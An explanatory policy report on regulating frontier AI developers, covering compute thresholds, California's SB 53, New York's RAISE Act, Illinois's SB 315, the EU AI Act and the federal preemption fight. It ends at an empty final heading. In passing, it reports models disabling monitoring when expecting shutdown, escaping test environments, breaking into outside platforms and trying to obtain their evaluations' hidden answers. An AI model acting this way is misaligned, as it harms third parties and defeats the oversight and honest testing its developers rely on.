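# Regulating Frontier AI Development: Gaps in the Law and the Relationship Between Governments and AI Developers

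## What is frontier AI, and what roles can governments take toward its developers?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of its time. Frontier models write software, work through scientific problems and operate computers, and few companies can afford to build them. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven such companies in May 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Governments write rules for these companies, test their models and buy from them. Some people also want governments to fund or own the companies. Much of the dispute over regulation is about which of these roles governments should take, and how early in a model's life they should start.

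### Who counts as a frontier developer

"Frontier" is a relative term, so the set of frontier models changes whenever someone builds a better one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad range of tests is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says a frontier model must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

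Definitions like these are hard to use in law because a company needs to know before it starts work whether the rules will apply, and nobody can measure a model's performance until the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group for Governor Gavin Newsom, therefore compares possible thresholds by how early and how easily each quantity can be measured and whether outsiders can check it.

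Training compute does well on the first two counts. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model, which Sexton likens to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Developers estimate it in advance for their budgets. It has also correlated fairly well with models' ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the "scaling laws" by which a model's prediction error falls steadily as compute and data grow. Few firms can afford the chips and electricity that very large training runs need, so a regulator who tracks compute can concentrate on those firms and leave everyone else alone.

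California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros (text reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The European Union sets its threshold for the strictest duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and EU officials can also designate a model that falls below it.

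Revenue is a much rougher proxy for capability and mainly indicates which companies can afford to comply. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue test, then set at $100 million, to an earlier draft of SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations, which is five times California's compute threshold and fifty times the EU's. It speculatively estimates 5×10^25 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which would be five times the EU's threshold but half of California's. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025 and more than $40 billion one year later, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*. Both figures are far above California's $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. A startup with $50 million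 in revenue that trained a model with 2×10^26 operations would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. It would have to publish a basic transparency report but not a safety framework, the written policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

Compute has well-known faults as a measure of danger. Better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer, which doesn't count toward the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on compute used to run the finished model. Caputo had warned in January 2025 that progress was moving away from pretraining, the first and largest phase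 of training, and toward "reasoning" at the time of use. California's definition partly addresses this concern by counting compute used for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't cover compute used after training.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell which developers have crossed the 10^26 threshold. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used Epoch AI's data in *Toward a Federal Framework* and counted three models above the threshold in May 2026. That count leaves out Claude Opus 4, which Epoch speculatively estimates at 1.5×10^26. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch had projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

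The California working group concluded that compute works best as an easy first filter, followed by closer scrutiny. That seems right, but unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 gives officials no power to cover a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The group also cautioned against generic company-size tests, because small firms can build influential models, as DeepSeek did. California's legislators kept the revenue test but acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models might need further legislation. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

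David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a lower proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. He argued that it would impose costs on small developers that rich laboratories could absorb more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Leading models now take roughly 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times that threshold.

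### Three kinds of risk

The first kind is misuse, such as when a person gets expert help from a model in making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network.

Malfunction is harm that nobody asked the model to do. Its gravest form is loss of control, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. The early evidence came from staged tests. In one cited by the California working group, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time when testers led it to expect a shutdown. The group doubted that such results showed any immediate danger. By November 2026, there were cases outside the laboratory. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

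Frontier AI may also have wider social effects, such as mass manipulation, violations of basic rights and large job losses. CSIS found that the US state bills cover only misuse and malfunction, while the EU's code of practice for developers also covers manipulation and rights. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. This definition leaves out harm that builds up over millions of ordinary conversations.

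### From training run to public release

A model passes through roughly five stages, though they overlap, because developers keep retraining and reconnecting the systems they use themselves.

To train a model, a developer feeds it vast amounts of data and then refines its behavior. During training, thieves could copy the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, or the model could acquire tendencies that its makers did not intend. Hardly anyone outside the developer can observe this process, though a cloud company may notice that a customer is using a great deal of computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, relied on cloud companies to report large training runs. Governments rely on developers' own reports of the total computing power used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared three jurisdictions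 and found that none had an independent technical means of checking these totals.

Next, the developer's staff test the model internally, probing for dangerous abilities and trying to provoke bad behavior. They may miss an ability, or the model may get out of the test environment. Outsiders see this stage only if the developer lets them in. CSIS reports that by mid-2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all had agreements with the US Commerce Department's testing center for testing before release. The center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026.

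The developer may then use the model inside the company, with or without plans to release it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and treat it as the least visible stage. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let a model change experimental code or launch training runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. An employee could cause harm with such a system, deliberately or through a careless instruction, and a fault in the model could spread to the systems it helps build.

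It is uncertain how much weaker the safeguards are for internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) offered the idea that they are weaker as speculation, because outsiders lack insight into these systems. Kwon and Casper are more confident and point to the helpful-only models. Either way, internal use produces no customer complaints or press reviews. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols companies must submit to the regulator before testing begins. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report what their in-house models can do, how staff use them, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so separate provisions cover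 internal use.

Developers release some models first to a few selected outsiders. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Sexton explains that such a limited release is meant to let chosen organizations patch their systems before attackers get the same tool. However, a partner could mishandle its access, and organizations without access remain exposed in the meantime. Everyone else also has to rely on what the partners and the developer choose to report about the model.

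After general release, anyone can use the model, or download it if the developer publishes the weights. Misuse can happen on a large scale, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Models that stay on the company's servers usually have their strongest safeguards at this stage, with training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and logged access. Users, researchers, journalists and rival firms all see the model, and companies often fix problems once the public notices them. By then, the developer may already have used the model to help build the next one.

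### Five roles for a government

A government's most familiar role is to make rules for developers and punish breaches. It need not write the technical standards itself. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how, under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended that the state do more by setting baseline standards that every AI company must meet.

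A government can also have its own staff test models for dangerous abilities. It can take this role without having any power to act on the results. CAISI's testing agreements with developers are voluntary.

As a customer, a government buys models for its offices and armed forces, and it can influence a product through contract terms without passing a law.

Governments can supply AI developers with computing power, data or money. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would serve startups and researchers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The cluster is still a plan, with a framework due by 1 January 2027 according to the listing in the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*. Supplying resources can also give a government leverage as a regulator. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an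 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests reserving the newest AI chips for companies that accept oversight.

Finally, a government could be an owner, by holding shares in a developer or building frontier models itself. The same 2025 paper proposes a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies, which would partly fit this role.

These roles can conflict. A government has reason, as a regulator, to want strict safeguards on autonomous weapons, but its military, as a customer, may want weapons that those safeguards would rule out because it fears less restrained adversaries. Sexton sees this conflict in the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic in early 2026. A developer in that position may have to refuse a customer that also has the power to regulate it.

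### The basic tools

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information, such as its safety framework or a serious incident. An audit goes further by having someone independent of the developer check whether its claims are accurate and its practices adequate.

Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it. It could apply to a model's release or, much earlier, to its training. According to CSIS, OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. Under an emergency order system, by contrast, developers may proceed without permission, but the government can suspend or restrict a particular model because of a specific danger. Newsom's administration asked for this kind of power in its November recommendations.

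Under liability law, a court makes a developer pay for harm it has caused, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, imposes no duties on developers by itself. If Congress preempted SB 53 and similar state laws, the federal statute could replace them with stricter requirements, weaker ones or none.

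## What does the law already require of frontier developers?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the binding rules in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers under these laws must study the risks of their models, write down how they handle those risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval to train or release a model.

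### Three state laws from one template

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024. He then convened the working group whose report shaped SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

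New York's bill was originally harsher, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it also brought key definitions into line with California's. Illinois copied much of the same text and added an audit requirement. Its bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

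The table gives the main terms from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
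| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers |
| Report at each release | All frontier developers; more content from large ones | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
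| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

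The safety framework is the core of all three laws. In it, a large developer must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its precautions and how it uses outside assessors. It must also describe how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using the model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around its overseers. The developer chooses the thresholds and precautions, but once it has published the framework, the state attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it.

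That makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but a developer may still change its framework whenever it likes if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore lawfully drop a commitment it finds inconvenient, and the public may not learn of the change for up to a month. New York asks for slightly more at the start. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The practical effect of this difference will depend on what officials accept.

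Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report each time it releases a model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in the "system card" that most already publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

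The incident rules are narrow, covering only four cases. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The fourth case is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. No injury is required, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

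Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that thieves have copied its model's weights and that someone has been hurt as a result. It must report to New York and Illinois by 4 March but has until 16 March in California. If more people are in imminent danger, it must also alert the police or another suitable authority within a day. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't delay reporting by prolonging its investigation.

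Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs officials to agree to it in New York and Illinois. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The public will see only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

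### Whistleblowers, auditors and fines

A state office that relies on a company's reports needs a way to learn when those reports are wrong. California and Illinois protect employees who report a violation, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee every month what it has done about the complaint. It must also brief its officers and directors on complaints each quarter, excluding anyone a complaint accuses.

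California also helps employees who sue over retaliation. An employee must first show that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. The employee can ask for an immediate injunction, and the judge can award legal fees.

These sections protect only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on another part of the system has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so everyone there depends on general labor law. Connecticut has copied the whistleblower protections but not the full set of frontier duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, its SB 5 has barred retaliation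 since 1 October 2026 and requires anonymous channels by January 2027.

Only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

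The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, including whether it has followed its own framework and has adequate internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe, so a company with a weak framework could in principle follow it faithfully and receive a clean report.

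The penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. OpenAI's revenue is more than $40 billion a year, so a $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of revenue and a $3 million penalty about 40 minutes. Penalties for several violations would add up, and a lawsuit by an attorney general would embarrass a company that markets itself as careful. Still, the fines alone wouldn't deter a company that expected to gain much from releasing a model early. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident or publish its transparency report faces no civil penalty under these sections. Private citizens can't sue under the New York or Illinois act.

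New York and Illinois will also make large developers register. A company that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in either state must file a statement of its identity, offices, main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Registration resembles licensing in that operating without a current statement is illegal, but neither act lets officials reject a developer's statement because its model is dangerous.

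New York's institutions are new. The state's AI oversight office, inside the Department of Financial Services, got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

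New York's office, unlike California's, can write rules that add to what developers must report or publish. Hochul has suggested going further and requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch," Spangler reported. The act authorizes rules that implement its provisions, which are almost entirely about transparency, so a kill-switch rule would probably need new legislation, or would at least face a serious challenge in court.

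### What SB 53 has produced so far

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, which is too short to tell whether it has made anyone safer. California's emergency office and attorney general will publish their first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports in January 2027. Until then, outsiders can read the companies' frameworks and release reports but can't tell how many incident reports the state has received or what it did about them.

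The most substantial study of the law is *Trust but Verify*, which researchers from GovAI and other institutions wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in November 2026. It describes the problem behind SB 53 as an evidence dilemma, in which legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and acting only after serious harm if they wait. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence now so that later rules can be better. By this standard, the law should be judged on the information it brings in, and the study lists much unfinished work. California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. It also needs more people and organizations able to evaluate models, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

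Those are large gaps for a law that depends on verification. Incident reports are of little use to an office that can't tell which ones matter. *Trust but Verify* credits SB 53 with inspiring legislators in New York and Illinois. That is the law's clearest effect so far, but it shows that legislators found the template acceptable, not that it works. One of the study's writers has since joined the California emergency office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. They are close to the subject and their knowledge of the details is valuable, but a more distant evaluator might start by asking whether the template was the right one.

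Newsom's November call for baseline standards implies that his administration no longer thinks it enough to let each developer choose its own precautions.

### The European Union's stricter version

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk," which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission decides.

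A provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole Union
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- keep adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

These duties go further than the American template. SB 53 requires a company to follow the plan it has written, whereas the AI Act requires it to reduce the risk, and the Commission can find that the company has not done enough. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

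The Act's wording is general, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Its safety chapter turns the four duties into a procedure. A developer writes a framework that sets out in advance which levels of risk it will accept. It then tests each model and estimates the risk from four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by release, with short delays allowed in some cases. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the developer can show that the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or that it could not find qualified evaluators.

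The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, depending on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer in the earlier example would have to report the theft within five days even if nobody had been hurt, whereas the three American states would not require a report.

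Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the legal duties it covers whether or not they sign. A signatory can cite the code to show that it complies, while a company that does not sign has to convince the Commission by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

For the first year, the Commission could do little to a company that ignored the rules. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through the model's interface or source code. It can order a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and as a last resort restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, 3% would be $1.2 billion, 400 times New York's highest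 penalty for a single violation. EU law on whistleblowers now also covers people who report breaches of the Act.

This is the strongest Western regime on paper, but its strength in practice depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to contradict a developer's own assessment and whether the Commission is willing to withdraw an American product that millions of Europeans use at work.

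### Britain and China

The United Kingdom relies mainly on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The institute has considerable technical expertise, but it cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. Existing regulators apply data protection, online safety and other general laws to AI products. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not introduced a bill to create them.

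China comes closer than the United States or Europe to controlling the release of AI models, but its main rules were written mostly with public content in mind and barely cover a model that stays inside the company. Under binding measures in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, this filing works as an approval. The tests give much attention to political content, discrimination and other unlawful output. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material. The 2023 measures have no compute threshold, and they exempt a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China.

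### How Washington gained a reporting rule and lost it

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 briefly required frontier developers to report to the federal government. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president obtain information from industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

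California later chose the same 10^26 figure (DLA Piper, 2025). Unlike California's law, the federal order applied to models in training and gave officials test results that they could compare with classified intelligence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

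The order was easy to revoke because Congress had never written the reporting rule into law. Federal laws on fraud, consumer protection and exports still apply to AI companies, but no federal statute requires them to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk or to report what they find. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, described federal action on AI regulation as still absent in July 2026.

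### The fight over preemption

With no federal rules in place, debate in Washington turned to whether states should be allowed to have their own. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by a vote of 99 to 1. An attempt to attach a similar provision to the annual defense bill also failed.

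President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would replace state AI laws with a single national framework but keep state rules on matters such as child safety.

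A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and the second argument is hard to make when no federal statute covers the subject. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act within days of the order. IAPP noted that the act was the first major state AI law to pass in defiance of the order.

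Political pressure and litigation have had more success in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued, the United States joined the case on the company's side, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. It passed a narrower one in its place, according to the law firm Akerman. The episode shows that a state may give way before any judge has ruled, but it is weak evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court, because the Colorado law regulated how AI systems treat people in decisions about them, not catastrophic risk.

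In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws for three years. A freeze that long could do damage that isn't obvious at first, because Congress would have to write permanent rules without the evidence those laws would have produced. If it started in early 2027 and covered SB 315, Illinois's first audits and the first years of New York's reporting would fall within it. More recent bills would instead leave stronger state laws standing. Lawyers call this a federal "floor", a national minimum that every developer must meet and that states may exceed. A "ceiling" would forbid states to go beyond the national rule.

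### One rule or several?

One argument for a single national rule is that a frontier model is the same in every state, and a developer will rarely build a separate safety process for one of them. The strictest large state therefore sets the rule for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Another argument is that state governments are poorly suited to handling catastrophic risk. Federal agencies hold the intelligence on biological weapons and foreign hackers, and the federal testing center already works with the developers. New York's office, by comparison, hired its first full-time employee less than four months before its law was due to take effect.

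Overlapping state laws also make developers duplicate work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork" of state AI laws. A large developer will soon have to file two registrations and send incident reports to at least three states on two different timetables. If twenty more states each add a requirement, the company's safety staff could spend much of their time filling out forms.

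For frontier models, though, the predicted patchwork of state laws has mostly not appeared yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that the three laws share nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have met most of what all three require. OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as a de facto national standard, under the name "reverse federalism." California and Illinois also preempt local rules on catastrophic risk. The complaint about a patchwork is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which differ more from state to state and cover many more companies.

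Supporters of state action can also point out that Congress has debated freezing state laws more than once without enacting anything in their place. Meanwhile the states, which CSIS calls "laboratories of democracy," have passed laws and improved on each other's work. New York set a reporting deadline of three days, compared with California's fifteen, and Illinois took up the audit requirement that California had dropped.

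States are less useful as laboratories for frontier AI laws than for laws such as the minimum wage. When one state raises its minimum wage, economists can compare it with its neighbor. They can't do that with frontier AI, because the same few companies serve every state and an audit for Illinois would affect the models that Texans use. Congress can still learn from state laws whether a duty is workable, what it costs and whether officials learn anything from it, though it would be harder to learn whether the duty prevents disasters. Congress knows less than that now, which is a good reason not to block these laws before they take effect.

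A floor seems the better design for the next few years. It would set one minimum for every developer, bring in federal expertise and let Illinois test whether audits are worthwhile. A ceiling would make more sense once Congress had passed duties at least as strong as the ones it displaced and had funded an agency to enforce them.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all let a developer follow a federal rule instead, if state officials recognize it as equivalent. In California and New York, this option applies only to incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of each report. In Illinois, it can apply to the whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this condition as unique to Illinois.

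## What does existing law leave uncovered?

Critics of the AI industry often say that a few companies are building very powerful systems with little regulation. That claim rests on four premises. The first, that serious risks arise before a model's release, is true everywhere. The other three describe the United States better than Europe: legal duties apply mainly at release, most duties require companies to disclose information and follow their own plans, and no authority has clear statutory power to demand a correction before harm occurs. The last of these is the hardest to judge.

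### Do serious risks arise before release?

Until 2026, the reasons to worry about unreleased models came mostly from staged tests and from the unusual access that companies give their in-house systems. That year, models under development began to reach other people's computers.

In May 2026, some of OpenAI's systems got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the systems were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. In July, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to get the hidden answers to their own evaluation. One of them was OpenAI's flagship,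 Sol, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that the company's technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model."

Anthropic and Google have described incidents similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Three days later, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cited systems that had recently got around testing safeguards as a reason for governments to act.

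The published accounts establish that a model can do moderate harm to outsiders before anyone has bought it. They mention disruption, intrusion and a large clean-up, but no deaths or injuries. They are weaker evidence about mass-casualty risks, which the American statutes mainly address.

### Does the law attach mainly to release?

The closest study of this premise is Kwon and Casper's January 2026 paper on internal deployment. It compares four texts: the EU's AI Act together with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Kwon and Casper examined whether each text covers models that a company uses only in-house, whether its checks can keep up with a constantly changing system, and whether officials could find out what a company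 is running. They found gaps in all four texts on all three questions.

The federal bill has the most obvious gap in coverage. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a very capable system internally for years without triggering that ban.

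California and New York do better because their laws explicitly mention internal use. They require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a model "extensively internally." Neither law defines "extensively," which could refer to hours of use, the number of staff using the model, or how far the company relies on the output. A developer could therefore argue that a model is still an experiment even if it writes much of the company's code.

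The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company has "put into service," which includes supplying them for its "own use." For general-purpose models, however, the main scope provision mentions only placing them on the market. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a model also counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. This would probably cover an in-house coding agent with access to company servers. The Act has a narrow exception for systems made solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think it should not cover a system that speeds up commercial development.

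An example from the paper shows how rules can fail to keep up with a changing system. A company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may have quite different abilities. Under the state laws, the company need not disclose anything between its quarterly summaries if its own criteria treat each change as minor. The EU's code ties reassessment to events, such as a model gaining new tools or more computing power at the time of use, but the provider still judges whether the change is material.

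Officials also have trouble finding out which systems exist. They can ask for records about a system only if they know about it, and usually only the company can tell them. New York's register will list large developers but not their internal models. In Europe, the detailed report on a model's abilities is due when the model goes on the market. For a system kept inside the company, the Commission mainly gets a high-level description of the company's safety process and reports of serious incidents.

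Kwon and Casper studied the wording of the law, so their paper doesn't show how often developers have escaped regulation through these gaps. Some of the paper is also out of date, since the Commission now has its enforcement powers and the Illinois audits should help with the information problem from 2028. But nothing since January has settled what "extensively" means or given regulators a list of internal systems. The law applies mainly at release, though it also covers some of what happens before.

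### Do developers only have to disclose and follow their own plans?

In the United States, state laws largely leave developers to set their own thresholds and precautions. This gives developers an awkward incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because a vague framework contains less to violate than a precise one.

The AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk, so the premise is false as a description of the Act. But the Act differs less from California's law than this requirement suggests. Its code of practice lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. Kwon and Casper warn that a developer could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there. The main difference from California is that the Commission can disagree with the developer. How useful that power is depends on whether the Commission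 learns enough about an internal system to assess its risk.

### Can anyone demand a correction before harm?

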